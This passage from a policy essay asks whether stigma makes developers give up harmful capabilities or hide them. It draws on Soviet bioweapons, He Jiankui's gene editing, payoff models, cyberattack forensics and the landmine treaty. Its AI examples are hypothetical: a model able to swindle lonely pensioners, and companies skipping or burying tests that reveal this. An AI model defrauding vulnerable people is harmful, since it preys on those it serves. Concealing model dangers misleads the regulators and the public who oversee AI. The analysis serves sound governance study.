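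Schilke and Reimann think the penalty may fade as AI becomes more common, and they advise employers to treat its use as normal and legitimate. That might well make people more honest about using AI to write a cover letter. Campaigners against AI that manipulates or kills people can't follow this advice, because they don't want anyone to see such AI as normal.

### Two taboos and the secret work that followed

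The Soviet biological weapons programme is the best-known case of a state agreeing to a prohibition and secretly violating it. It began in the 1920s and became by far the largest and most sophisticated programme of its kind, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. CISSM, a security research centre at the University of Maryland, reports that the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion at the end of 1971, a few months before the Biological Weapons Convention was signed.

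Britain's draft of the convention included a ban on research and on-site verification. The Americans and Soviets negotiated the final text, which contained neither. So when the convention came into force in 1975, the Soviet Union was violating a treaty that gave nobody the right to inspect its laboratories. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat and kept to that story until the Soviet Union collapsed.

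The Soviet Union had kept the programme secret long before 1972, as it did with most military work, so the secrecy did not begin with the taboo. Rivalry better explains at least part of the programme's growth. *Book details soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) summarizes a history by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who interviewed former Soviet weapons scientists. They argue that officials appear to have increased anthrax production because they wrongly believed that the United States was doing the same. The United States had renounced its programme in 1969. This is an example of Carnegie and Carson's threat mechanism, although the violation the officials were responding to didn't exist.

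The Soviet government also had a legal reason for secrecy, because after 1975 it couldn't admit to the programme without admitting that it had broken the treaty. Stigma probably mattered too. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, says that from 1949 the Soviet Union falsely accused the United States of using biological weapons all over the world, most famously in Korea. It would hardly have made these accusations if it had thought that nobody minded such weapons. After decades of making them, revealing an arsenal of its own would also have looked especially bad.

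The prohibition didn't keep the Soviet programme from growing, but it did limit what the Soviet Union could do with the weapons, since a government can't deter an attack with weapons it denies having. There is also no confirmed case of Soviet forces using these weapons in war after 1972, although fear of retaliation could explain that as well as the taboo does.

He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, conducted a much smaller experiment. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. Most scientists considered this unacceptable, at least until the technique was much safer, and Chinese guidelines had prohibited it since 2003. Investigators from Guangdong province found that he had forged an ethics approval and had other people take blood tests in place of the fathers, who had HIV. In December 2019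 a court sentenced him to three years in prison.

He had reason to hide the work from the authorities, who would have stopped it. But if he had mainly feared disgrace, he would have stayed quiet after the birth too. Instead, he had hired an American publicist and recorded videos for YouTube, and he told a conference in Hong Kong that he felt proud. He seems to have expected people to admire him once the babies were born healthy. The court also concluded that he had wanted fame and profit. Ambition therefore explains the project better than stigma does, while law and stigma together explain why he kept it secret until the birth.

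The silence of the people around He Jiankui is better evidence that taboos make people look away. Several American scientists knew of his plans and did not make them public. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised one of He's companies, learned of the pregnancy by email in April 2018. Mello replied that he disapproved and would rather not hear more. Colleagues who disapproved mostly stayed out of it, and the public learned of the experiment only after the twins were born. Miller, by contrast, expects colleagues to report AI researchers who do something most people find evil.

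The taboo probably did make the work smaller and worse. He Jiankui recruited only eight couples, and three children were born. Scientists who later read parts of his unpublished paper found that he had not reproduced the natural mutation he was trying to copy, a mistake that open review might have caught before he implanted an embryo. In the five years after his conviction, no other scientist announced the birth of a gene-edited baby. The law is part of the reason, because China made implanting edited embryos a crime in 2021. The Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said in 2019 that he wanted to try something similar, and Russia's health ministry responded that it was too early.

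### How a company can stay silent without lying

A company can hide information in subtler ways than forging documents. In *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, Ezell and Bucknall describe four, based on the history of the tobacco, drug and chemical industries. A company can influence what research is done and how, control who sees the results, shape how much people trust the evidence, and avoid acknowledging that a risk exists.

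The company with the swindling model could do all four. It could drop the test with the lonely pensioner, or run it only with young engineers who are hard to fool. Either would be the avoided testing that Polinsky and Shavell's model predicts. It could send the finding to its lawyers and keep it from the sales staff, who could honestly tell clients they knew of no problem. If a university team found the same ability, the company could pay for a second study that disputed the team's methods. Its managers could all know about the problem from corridor conversations without entering it in the company's list of risks.

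The company could do most of this without making a false statement, so a rule against lying wouldn't stop it. Ezell and Bucknall propose seven kinds of policy in response, including protection for people who report risks, limits on confidentiality and requirements to run experiments.

The industries Ezell and Bucknall draw on are weaker evidence about stigma. American cigarette makers were publicly disputing the link between smoking and cancer by 1954, when smoking was still respectable. They wanted to protect their sales and avoid lawsuits. Much of the disgrace came later, partly because the public found out what the companies had hidden. Their comparison helps show what an AI company could do, but it can't show how many do it or whether shame would be the reason.

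People who think stigma restrains development can fairly reply that hidden work is usually worse. A secret project can't advertise for staff, and ambitious researchers may avoid it because they couldn't publish their findings. It can't easily share costs with partners or ask outsiders to look for mistakes. If disapproval turns a large open programme into a small secret one, it has reduced development as well as driven it into hiding. He Jiankui's experiment fits this description well.

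At its peak, the Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, and it continued for well over a decade after the Biological Weapons Convention came into force. A government that controlled the newspapers, the borders and its scientists' careers could keep a programme that large secret. It also hid much of the work inside institutes with ordinary civilian purposes, such as making vaccines. By the mid-1970s, the Americans had closed their publicly known programme, while the hidden Soviet one was growing.

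An AI company can't stop its engineers from resigning and talking to a journalist. But if a dangerous capability comes with a respectable product, the company has no separate project to hide. It can recruit openly, publish papers and raise money for better customer service. It only has to keep a test result secret. The reply about small, slow projects therefore works best for capabilities that need separate, deliberate work, such as connecting a model to a missile launcher.

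## The case that it depends on detection and on what is punished

On the third view, stigma can lead developers either to hold back or to keep quiet, and a small payoff model shows when to expect each. The model's numbers are invented for illustration.

### Building openly, hiding or giving up

Suppose a capability is worth V to a developer, in profit or military advantage. If the developer builds it openly, stigma reduces that value by S, leaving V − S. If the developer builds it in secret, secrecy reduces the value by k, for instance because the developer has to turn down outside help. Outsiders may still find out, with probability p, and the developer then suffers the stigma plus an extra penalty, c, for having hidden the capability. Building in secret is therefore worth V − k − p(S + c) on average. Not building is worth 0. The same calculation applies to keeping or removing a capability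 that nobody planned, such as skill at defrauding pensioners.

Let V = 60, k = 5 and c = 20. The developer's payoffs are then:

| Stigma (S) | Build openly | Hide, 20% chance of exposure | Hide, 80% chance of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 49 | 31 |
| 50 | 10 | 41 | −1 |
| 100 | −40 | 31 | −41 |
| 260 | −200 | −1 | −169 |

With a 20 per cent chance of exposure, the developer builds openly until S passes about 11, hides until S passes 255, and then gives up. With an 80 per cent chance, it builds openly until S passes 60 and then gives up without ever hiding. Landmines are probably closer to the second case, and an embarrassing test result in a company's files is closer to the first.

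With these numbers, once p reaches about 69 per cent, hiding is never the best choice, whatever the level of stigma. Building openly becomes worthless when S equals V. If hiding is also worthless then, the developer goes straight from building openly to giving up. This happens when p is at least (V − k)/(V + c), which is 55/80 here.

Suppose that 100 identical developers each face a 20 per cent chance of exposure, and a campaign raises S from 10 to 50. Before the campaign, the public knows that all 100 have the capability. Afterwards they all hide it, and the public learns of about 20. The campaigners see an 80 per cent fall, although all 100 developers still have the capability.

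Real developers differ in how much they want a capability, and stigma stops some of them even when detection is poor. With a 20 per cent chance of exposure, raising the stigma, S, from 10 to 100 raises the minimum value at which a capability is worth building from 10 to 29. With an 80 per cent chance, the same increase raises that minimum from 10 to 100. More stigma without more detection therefore leads to a lot of concealment and a little restraint, mostly among developers that didn't much want the capability.

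Some research on regulation also suggests that detection matters more than the size of the penalty. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else* describes work by Jodi Short and Michael Toffel on companies that promise to police themselves. Monitoring by regulators did more than threats to make companies keep those promises. Short adds that activists can provide "another set of eyeballs". If so, a campaign can raise p as well as S, especially if it funds outside testing and condemns what the tests find. For AI, p may currently be low. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that AI development is so opaque that companies' safety claims are difficult or impossible to check.

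### The price of owning up

A developer that builds openly is certain to incur S, while one that hides incurs more, but only if it is caught. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, analysed the same choice for people who break the law. Someone who reports an offence is sure to face a penalty r, while someone who stays silent faces a penalty s with probability p. Reporting makes sense only if r is no more than p × s.

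Suppose the fine for a concealed chemical spill is 100 and regulators catch 20 per cent of offenders. A company gains by reporting only if the fine for a reported spill is below 20. If regulators catch 80 per cent, any fine below 80 is low enough. The fewer offenders regulators catch, the lower the fine for a reported spill has to be.

Kaplow and Shavell show that such a discount need not encourage spills. If the fine for a reported spill is exactly 20, a company deciding how careful to be faces an expected fine of 20 per spill whether or not it plans to report. The discount therefore leaves deterrence unchanged, and regulators save the cost of investigating companies that come forward.

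In the payoff model, a developer facing S = 50 and a 20 per cent chance of exposure expects to lose 19 by hiding, 5 from secrecy and 14 from possible exposure. If people reduced their disapproval of developers that owned up from 50 to 19, this developer would have no reason to hide, and the capability would be no more attractive to build than before.

A regulator can write a discount like this into a schedule of fines, but nobody sets the level of public disapproval. Schilke and Reimann's experiments suggest that people judge those who are exposed more harshly than those who confess, so those who confess do get some discount. But where detection is poor, the discount would have to be very large. People who learn that a company's AI can swindle pensioners probably won't disapprove 60 per cent less because the company told them itself.

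Even the law often reduces penalties too little to encourage self-reporting. Kaplow and Shavell observe that authorities often offer only modest reductions, even when offenders have a good chance of escaping punishment. They add that some people stay silent because they don't realize they have done anything wrong, which could easily be true of a developer with an untested AI model.

In 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced reduced penalties for companies that found, reported and corrected their own violations. Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues (2002) found in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* that the policy encouraged companies to come forward, but that the violations they reported were minor compared with those the agency's own inspections uncovered. Perhaps the reduced penalties were enough to get companies to report small violations but not serious ones, since reporting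 those could also lead to lawsuits and bad publicity. Or inspectors may have concentrated on the worst polluters, which would produce the same pattern.

### Deciding whether to test

In the discussion so far, the developer has known what it built. An AI developer often has to run a test to find out what its system can do, and it may prefer not to know.

Let q be the chance that an unwanted trait is present, F the developer's own gain from finding and fixing it, L the developer's loss from a record showing that it knew about the trait, and t the cost of the test. A developer that tests and finds the trait gains F and loses L, so it tests only if q(F − L) is greater than t.

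If q = 0.3, F = 20 and t = 2, the developer tests only when L is below about 13. Testing brings an expected 4.5 when L is 5, which is more than the test costs, but only 1.5 when L is 15. Once L exceeds F, the developer won't test even if the test is free, so a grant to pay for testing would achieve nothing.

L is high when people blame a developer mainly for what it knew, because testing then takes away its excuse of ignorance. If people blamed it just as much for failing to test, L would be 0 and the test would be well worth running. Penalties for concealment can discourage testing further, because only a developer that knows something can be guilty of hiding it. A larger c may lead a developer that used to hide bad results to stop running the tests that produce them.

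Polinsky and Shavell's model shows how that excuse works in a market. Buyers can't tell whether a silent firm is hiding bad news or never looked for any, so they distrust it somewhat but don't assume the worst. Suppose a product is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. The firm earns 25 if buyers know it is safe, 1 if they know it is dangerous and 9 if nobody knows.

If the firm must disclose whatever it finds, it earns 13 on average after a test, compared with 9 without one, so testing is worth 4. If it may stay silent, buyers' suspicion lowers a silent firm's profit from 9 to 5 in this example. The firm then earns 25 half the time and 5 the other half after a test, or 15 on average, compared with 5 without one, so testing is worth 10. If a test costs 7, the firm will run it only if it may keep the result to itself.

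Polinsky and Shavell find that society can be better off under either rule, and they could not identify a simple condition for when each is better. Their result also depends on what the law punishes. If a firm pays only for harm it caused through carelessness, a duty to disclose still discourages testing. But if it pays for all the harm its product causes, however careful it was, the disclosure rule makes no difference. Buyers know the firm will compensate them, so bad news doesn't reduce sales, and the firm wants to know its risks to set its prices. By analogy, stigma should discourage testing less if it falls on developers whose systems cause harm, whether or not they knew of the danger.

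Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, examine the worry that companies check their own compliance with environmental law too rarely because they fear that others will use the findings against them. They propose making fines depend on how hard a company investigated, so that a company that didn't look would be fined more and ignorance would be less of an excuse.

American states tried another approach, protecting what companies found in their own audits. Guerrero and Innes compared the effects of different state laws on toxic pollution from 1989 to 2003. Laws that kept these audits confidential, or gave limited immunity for violations that companies reported, tended to reduce pollution. Sweeping immunity increased it. In the payoff model's terms, lowering L encouraged companies to look for problems, but removing most of the penalty for the violation itself gave them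 less reason to prevent violations.

### What lawyers do after a cyberattack

The way lawyers handle cyberattacks is more direct evidence that companies avoid creating damaging records. After an attack, a company usually hires forensic investigators to find out how the attackers got in. If customers sue, their lawyers will want to see what the investigators wrote.

Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) conducted 69 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and others for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*. None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half routinely told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in fewer than 5 per cent of cases, because "we would have to document all the screw ups".

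In 2020 a court refused to keep confidential a forensic report on an attack on the bank Capital One, which allows a rough comparison of before and after. One lawyer estimated that clients received written reports in 75 per cent of cases before the ruling and in at most 25 per cent since. Other courts also narrowed confidentiality protection. According to *Privilege Under Pressure*, a review of the cases by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, one court protected documents only if a company had created them mainly because of an identifiable or impending lawsuit. Companies still needed to know how attackers had got in, so written reports probably became rarer because they now carried more legal risk. The figures are one lawyer's recollection, but several other lawyers described the same change.

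Many of the lawyers thought a spoken briefing was enough. Investigators disagreed, and one pointed out that nobody can usefully read out 7,000 internet addresses for a company to block. Without a report, a company also finds it harder to check later whether it has fixed the problems, and its technical staff have less to show managers when they ask for money. Some lawyers were more willing to allow a report when the company's defences had been good, so the failures that other companies most need to learn from are the least documented.

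Under the testing formula, a developer that wouldn't test if it had to write a report may do so if the results are only spoken. Suppose that F = 20 and L = 15 with a written report, so the developer doesn't test. If it keeps the results oral, it learns less and F falls to 12, but L falls to 3. The developer now tests, because testing brings an expected 2.7 and costs 2. An AI company in this position would know something about its model's dangers but have little to show a regulator, or its own engineers a year later.

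The interviews also suggest that fear of lawsuits affected what companies recorded more than whether they tested. Most interviewees thought it did little to stop companies from testing their defences before an attack, since the benefits were so much larger than the risk. But some lawyers had alarming findings toned down, and one told investigators to leave a bad report in draft.

AI developers may have less reason to look for problems in their models than companies that protect themselves by fixing holes in their own networks. A developer that stops its model from swindling pensioners mainly protects the pensioners. Its own gain, F, could therefore be much smaller than the benefit to everyone else, and a modest L could be enough to deter it from looking.

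Interviews can't establish how common these practices are, and the lawyers worried more about lawsuits than about disgrace. Some interviewees also suspected that specialist law firms exaggerate the need for confidentiality because it brings them business. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI systems, predicts that AI companies will likewise bury forensic findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence. This prediction is based on experience with cyber insurance, not on findings about AI.

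### What the payoff model leaves out

The payoff model includes stigma only as a penalty, so it omits the main claim of those who think stigma restrains development, which is that disapproval changes what people want. If engineers find a project repugnant and managers take no pride in it, V falls. At S = 50 and a 20 per cent chance of exposure, hiding is worthwhile only if V is above 19, so a change of attitude that cut V from 60 to 15 would end the project even if detection did not improve.

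The chance of exposure isn't fixed either, because staff can leak. If each person who knows a secret has an independent 2 per cent chance of revealing it, a secret shared by 11 people has about a 20 per cent chance of coming out, and one shared by 80 people has about an 80 per cent chance. A large project is therefore harder to hide than a test result that only a few managers know about. If stigma makes staff more willing to talk, as Miller expects, it raises p along with S. But He Jiankui's confidants kept quiet despite their disapproval, and the Soviet biological weapons programme stayed secret for years despite its size.

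Carnegie and Carson's work suggests that exposing one violator can lead others to do the same, so better detection may restrain the developer that outsiders catch but encourage its rivals. *Catastrophic Liability* notes that competition already pushes AI companies to prioritize rapid capability gains over thorough safety practices.

A campaign that gets most developers to give up a capability may make it more valuable to the rest. Suppose S is 80 and the chance of exposure is 80 per cent. A developer that values the capability at 60 gives it up. But if its rivals have left the market, their customers may raise V to 100, and the developer can then build openly and gain 20. For weapons the effect can be the opposite, since a government may want one mainly because it thinks its enemy has one, as Soviet officials did with anthrax. Each country that gives up the weapon then makes it easier for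 the next to do so, provided the others can tell that it has.

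## Landmines: did states stop, or stop saying so?

Between 1998 and 2014, the number of governments that seemed to be making, selling or laying antipersonnel mines fell sharply. The published counts would have fallen whether governments stopped or just stopped admitting it, though people often cite the drop as proof that stigma can end the use of a weapon. Mines are a good test of which happened, because they can be found in the ground even if no government admits to laying them.

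The Mine Ban Treaty, which 122 countries signed in Ottawa in December 1997, came into force in March 1999. Its members promise never to use, make, acquire, stockpile or transfer mines that a person can set off by touching or approaching them. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their minefields, and they must report on their progress every year. No international inspectorate routinely checks these reports. In 1998 the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) founded a research network, Landmine Monitor, to monitor governments' compliance. ICBL's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) explains that the network relies mainly on public information and doesn't report from war zones. Its researchers belong to the campaign, so they would like the treaty to look successful, but they also have good reason to expose governments that cheat.

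### The record up to 2014

By Bower's count, 15 governments used mines in 1998, but only about two a year did by 2014. At least 50 countries had once produced mines, and 12 still kept the capacity. About 34 had regularly exported them, but by 2014 researchers could no longer confirm any transfers between states.

A government can't lower the count of landmine producers by keeping quiet. Landmine Monitor (2025) still listed 12 countries, but only four of them (India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea) appeared to be actively producing or developing mines. The other eight, including Cuba and Singapore, were listed because they had not promised never to make mines in future. A government could make that promise falsely, but it would risk a worse scandal if someone found the factory.

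The same edition of the Monitor also counted 94 member countries that had finished destroying their stocks, more than 55 million mines altogether. Governments supplied most of these figures, and a few may have kept some mines back. But a government that only wanted to look respectable could have signed the treaty and let the deadline for destroying its stocks pass, as a few did.

The United States never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, but for decades it behaved much like a member. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, notes that the United States used banned mines only once in that time, in Afghanistan in 2002, and made no new ones. It also refrained from exporting them until 2024. This fits Bower's argument that the treaty influenced countries outside it, but the treaty can't explain how the restraint began, because the American moratorium on exports dates from 1992, five years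 before the treaty opened for signature.

### Why mines are hard to hide

Many mines are found when they injure someone, and clearance teams find many of the others. MAG, a charity that removes mines, reports in *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026) that clearance teams destroyed 115,000 antipersonnel mines in 2025. An experienced deminer can usually identify a mine's model and can often tell from the casing and the soil whether it has been there for two months or twenty years. If an army scatters mines by rocket, pieces of the rockets are left behind too.

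Outsiders still miss some mine use, so the drop in reported users could partly reflect secrecy. Suppose that all 15 governments that were laying mines in 1998 had continued, and that outsiders had only a 20 per cent chance of catching each one in a given year. Researchers would then have reported about three users a year, close to the number they did report. But the names would have kept changing, and within ten years outsiders would have caught about 13 of the 15 at least once. Instead, a few governments, above all Myanmar's, appeared repeatedly, and most of the others disappeared from the lists. Secrecy could explain this only if the chance of discovery was much lower than 20 per cent, or if the governments that disappeared were unusually good at hiding.

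Casualty figures give a rough second check. The Monitor recorded about 25 casualties a day in 1999 and about nine a day in 2013. Some of that fall came from clearing old minefields and from wars ending, and the totals include people hurt by unexploded shells and by rebels' improvised mines, so they don't measure how many new mines governments laid. But casualties do seem to rise when armies return to using mines. Casualties from factory-made antipersonnel mines tripled between 2020 and 2024, to 1,540, as Russia laid mines in Ukraine and Myanmar's army used more of them. If a dozen other governments had been secretly laying mines around 2010, casualties would probably have risen then too.

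Both checks concern use. Outsiders know much less about stockpiles and production, because stored mines injure nobody and a factory that makes grenades can also make mines. Even when a mine is found in the ground, it can be hard to tell who laid it. In July 2025, Thailand accused Cambodia, a treaty member, of laying mines along their disputed border, and Cambodia denied it. The denial was at least conceivable, because Cambodia's countryside is full of mines from earlier wars. The Monitor's next edition, summarized in ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), reported evidence of mine use in the border region but did not confirm who was responsible.

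### Members that broke the rule quietly

A country that uses mines after joining the treaty has more reason to hide it than one that never joined, because it has broken the law as well as a norm. Yemen joined in 1998 and declared in 2002 that it had destroyed its stock. In 2011, during the uprising against President Ali Abdullah Saleh, his Republican Guard laid mines at Bani Jarmooz, near the capital. The government said nothing about it. In 2013, journalists and Human Rights Watch publicized the injuries to villagers there, and that November the prime minister's office admitted that a violation had occurred.

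By then Saleh had been out of office for more than a year, so the new government could blame its predecessor, and the admission did it little harm. In the payoff model's terms, admission now carried less stigma for the government, while further denial had become risky because the evidence was already public.

Yemen may also have misreported its stock. After fighters there used more mines in 2015 and 2016, Human Rights Watch concluded that either the 2002 declaration was wrong or the mines had come from another source after it. Outsiders learned of the mines at Bani Jarmooz within two years, but had no good reason to doubt the declaration for over a decade.

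The second case is Izium, a Ukrainian city that Russian forces occupied from the spring of 2022 until September. Soon after Ukraine recaptured it, Human Rights Watch researchers found that rockets had scattered small plastic "petal" mines over nine areas in and around the city, often near places where Russian troops had stayed. They concluded that Ukrainian forces had almost certainly fired the rockets. Health workers told them that the mines had injured nearly 50 civilians. Ukraine's defence ministry answered that it respected its international obligations but that, until the war ended, it would not discuss the weapons it used.

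We can't tell from that reply which motive mattered most. An army at war has military reasons not to discuss its weapons, even those that carry no stigma. But Ukraine also depended on governments that had banned mines and were paying to remove them. In 2024 it received $252 million from abroad for clearing mines and helping their victims, a third of all such funding worldwide. Admitting that its own forces had used mines would have embarrassed it in front of its donors.

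Ukraine had been open about owning petal mines, however. It had reported for years that it had millions left over from the Soviet army, and it had publicly missed its June 2010 deadline for destroying them. Investigators in Izium therefore already knew that Ukraine had the weapon. Ukraine was silent only about using it, perhaps because other treaty members treated late destruction as an administrative failure, whereas firing the mines at an occupied city would have been a scandal.

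The treaty's main tool for disclosure is its members' yearly reports. Nearly every member has filed its first report, which lists its stocks and minefields. Fewer file the yearly updates. Roughly three-quarters of members did so in the early 2000s, but only about half did in many later years.

Boredom is a more likely explanation for the missing reports than growing concealment. Many members have no mines, and an official in a small foreign ministry who has ticked "nothing to report" for years may stop filing. Missing reports are more worrying when a country has minefields to clear. In 2024 nine such members, including Eritrea, Nigeria and Sudan, either released no land for safe use or didn't report on it. Several of them were at war or very poor, so they may have failed to do the work rather than tried to hide anything.

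The reports would be stronger evidence of honesty if countries with embarrassing facts to report filed as often as the rest. Some do, including Greece, which has acknowledged for years that it still owns mines it should have destroyed by March 2008. But a government that has secretly kept mines can also file on time and leave them out, as Yemen may have done, so even a high filing rate would not prove that the reports are honest.

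Few cases of secret use by members are known, and outsiders discovered both of these within about two years. Members therefore seem mostly to have refrained from using mines rather than hidden their use. It is less certain what they have done with their stocks, because nobody outside the government counts them.

### The governments that left in the open

Since 2022 the pattern has partly reversed. The table compares Bower's figures with those in the two latest editions of the Monitor.

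| | Late 1990s | 2014 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments using mines | 15 | About 2 a year | 5 |
| Countries making mines or keeping the option | At least 50 | 12 | 12, before the latest withdrawals |
| Exports | About 34 regular exporters | No confirmed transfers | Two American transfers to Ukraine; Iran advertising mines for sale |

The five users in the latest edition are Russia, Ukraine, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran. Mines and other explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) reports a 10 per cent increase in a year.

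Five members also left the treaty, the first to do so. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025 and Finland in January 2026. Poland's withdrawal took effect on 20 February, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). All five cited the danger from Russia. Lebanon joined in the same period, leaving the treaty with 162 members, down from 166.

Abramson reports that three of the five, Finland, Lithuania and Poland, planned new mine production. *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms* (Newdick, 2026) reports that by October 2026 Finland was moving to restart its domestic industry and planned to make a million mines. Finland had destroyed about as many to meet its obligations, finishing only in 2015.

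Finland openly defied the stigma against landmines, although it presented them as a regrettable necessity. It debated its withdrawal from the treaty in parliament, gave the required six months' notice and let the press report the size of its mine order. Campaigners publicly condemned the plan. Overton (2026), in *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines*, warned that it could undo decades of humanitarian progress.

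The payoff model suggests why a state in Finland's position would leave the treaty openly rather than cheat. Suppose mines are worth 60 to a government, the stigma of having them is 100, and the chance of exposure is 80 per cent. As before, secrecy reduces the payoff by 5, and getting caught adds a penalty of 20 to the stigma. The government gives up mines. If a more dangerous neighbour then doubles their value to 120, having them openly is worth 20 and hiding them is worth 19, so the government leaves the treaty, though openness is only slightly better than hiding. If it leaves with four other states, and sharing the stigma reduces it to 50 for each, openness is worth 70 and hiding 59.

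With only a 20 per cent chance of exposure, though, hiding would be worth 91 and openness 20 at the original level of stigma, so the government would do better to stay in the treaty and cheat. The Soviet Union did roughly this with germ weapons, although it could have withdrawn from the Biological Weapons Convention with three months' notice.

Governments also have reasons to be open about mines that have little to do with shame. To deter an invasion, a government needs the invader to know it has mines, even if it keeps their exact positions secret. Training conscripts to lay them and paying a factory to produce them would also be hard to hide in a democracy with a free press. Finland would therefore lose a good deal more from secrecy than the 5 in the example. The exits show that these governments preferred openness for this weapon. They are weaker evidence that the same governments would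 be open about something that works just as well in secret.

The treaty doesn't let a country's withdrawal take effect while it is fighting a war, so in July 2025 Ukraine instead told the other members that it was suspending the treaty's operation. The treaty has no provision for this. At their meeting that December, the members rejected the suspension and asked Ukraine to keep working with them. UN News (2025) reported indications that Ukraine had used new mines in 2024 and 2025, apparently dropping some from drones, though the scale was unclear. The Monitor's researchers also found Ukrainian social media posts suggesting that companies and private individuals were making mines and did not fear exposure.

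Between Izium and the suspension, Ukraine went from refusing to discuss its weapons to announcing that the treaty no longer bound it. Ukraine still looked for a legal justification, which Bower and Price would take as a sign that it cared about the norm.

The United States also loosened its policy. In November and December 2024, the Biden administration announced two transfers of mines to Ukraine as a limited exception to its rules. On 2 December 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo that rescinded the previous restrictions. It let American forces use mines anywhere in the world and left some decisions to field commanders, provided the mines were "non-persistent", meaning they stop working after a set time. The treaty bans these mines too. The public learned of the memo from *The Washington Post* 17 days later, so this change was less public than the European ones, but the administration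 wasn't hiding a weapon it claimed not to have.

### What the exits cost, and what they say about identity

Disapproval restrains a government only if others act on it, and the penalties for leaving the treaty were mild. Delegations criticized the withdrawals at the December 2025 meeting, but some said they understood the security concerns. The final report expressed "regret" and called the exits a setback. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this was too weak. None of the five states that withdrew lost its place in NATO or the European Union, and no member imposed sanctions. Adler-Nissen's definition of stigma requires a loss of status as well as a label, and these states lost little status.

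One explanation is that their allies could imagine themselves in the same position. Another is that the five acted as a group. Ministers from Poland and the Baltic states recommended withdrawal in a joint statement in March 2025, and Finland's prime minister said much the same in April. A country that left alone would have had to defend its decision by itself at every meeting. Carnegie and Carson's pessimism mechanism may also have contributed, since each announcement made the next one look less unusual, but shared fear of Russia would have produced the same sequence.

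The exits are a particular problem for Bower's argument, because he had used Finland and Poland as leading examples of states whose identity had changed. Both had stayed out of the treaty for years for military reasons before joining in 2012. In his account, they came to feel that a modern European country didn't use such weapons. If that feeling had become part of how officials saw their country, the greater threat from Russia should not have removed it within three years of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

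The identity may never have been more than a wish to fit in with other European governments. When several of those governments wanted mines again, fitting in no longer required giving them up. But Finland kept destroying its stock after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, when it could have found an excuse to stop. A purely strategic government would at least have delayed. So the norm seems to have survived a moderate rise in the threat and failed after a much larger one. If mines had been truly taboo, even proposing a million of them would have ended a minister's career. The pattern is roughly what one would expect if governments weighed disapproval against other considerations.

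Finland had also kept some means of returning to mines. The treaty allows members to retain mines for training and research, and Finland disclosed that it had kept more than 12,000, among the most of any country. A government that gives up a weapon but keeps the knowledge, samples and industry can reverse its decision fairly quickly, so the number of mines it destroyed is a poor guide to how long its restraint will last.

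### Did the treaty only attract countries that didn't need mines?

Even if most treaty members really stopped using mines, stigma may not have been the cause. Countries choose whether to sign, and if those that signed were mostly the ones with no use for mines, they would have behaved the same way without the treaty. The political scientist Kristian Gleditsch and three co-authors addressed this selection problem in a 2018 study of why governments and rebel groups commit to giving up mines.

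Suppose that 80 of 100 countries never need mines and the other 20 each use them in half of all years. The 80 sign a treaty banning them and the 20 refuse. In an average year, no member uses mines and ten non-members do. A campaigner could cite the members' perfect record, although the treaty changed nothing.

Some of the evidence fits fairly well with the view that states join the treaty when they don't need mines. The Marshall Islands, which joined in 2025, has no army. Angola signed in 1997 but openly went on laying mines during its civil war, and ratified the treaty only in 2002, after the fighting had ended. The five countries that left did so when they came to think they needed mines. Russia, China and India, which have large armies and tense borders, never joined.

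But selection explains a difference between members and non-members better than it explains a fall in the total. In the imaginary example, ten countries a year use mines both before and after the treaty, whereas the real number of users fell from 15 to about two. A sceptic needs another cause to explain that fall, such as fewer wars between regular armies or better weapons to replace mines. Both probably contributed, but neither explains very well why dozens of countries that had made or exported mines in peacetime stopped within a few years, since a factory can sell to foreign customers without a war at home. Weak demand might partly explain it, because selling mines is less profitable once most armies have promised not to buy them, but that fall in demand is itself an effect of the treaty.

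The best counterexamples are countries that joined while they were fighting. Colombia ratified the treaty in 2000, during its war with the FARC guerrillas, who laid mines throughout. The government still destroyed its stockpile by 2004 and later cleared the minefields around its own military bases. Afghanistan joined in 2002, and its government then fought the Taliban for almost twenty years, but researchers did not confirm any return to mine use by its army in that time. Lebanon has now joined too, although Israel and Hezbollah fought a war on its territory as recently as 2024.

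These governments had a plausible military use for mines and gave them up anyway. They may have done so partly to satisfy donors and allies, since Colombia and Afghanistan relied heavily on foreign aid, and Afghanistan's army fought beside soldiers from countries that had banned mines. Even if they did, the selection objection, which holds that members had no need of mines in the first place, still fails for these governments. But their dependence suggests that the opinion of particular donors and allies often restrained them, and a government that no longer needed those donors might decide differently.

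The countries on Russia's border provide a further check because they face the same potential enemy. Norway borders Russia and belongs to NATO, like the five countries that left, but it has stayed in the treaty, whose text was produced at talks it hosted in 1997. Norway may need mines less, because its border with Russia is only about 200 kilometres long, compared with more than 1,300 for Finland. But border length alone doesn't explain the difference, since Lithuania left and its only border with Russia, with the Kaliningrad region, is not much longer than Norway's. Norway's long association with the ban probably made leaving more embarrassing. Lithuania had more reason to leave despite the embarrassment, because it also borders Belarus and has far less territory to retreat into.

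## Cluster munitions: what stigma did to manufacturers and heavy users

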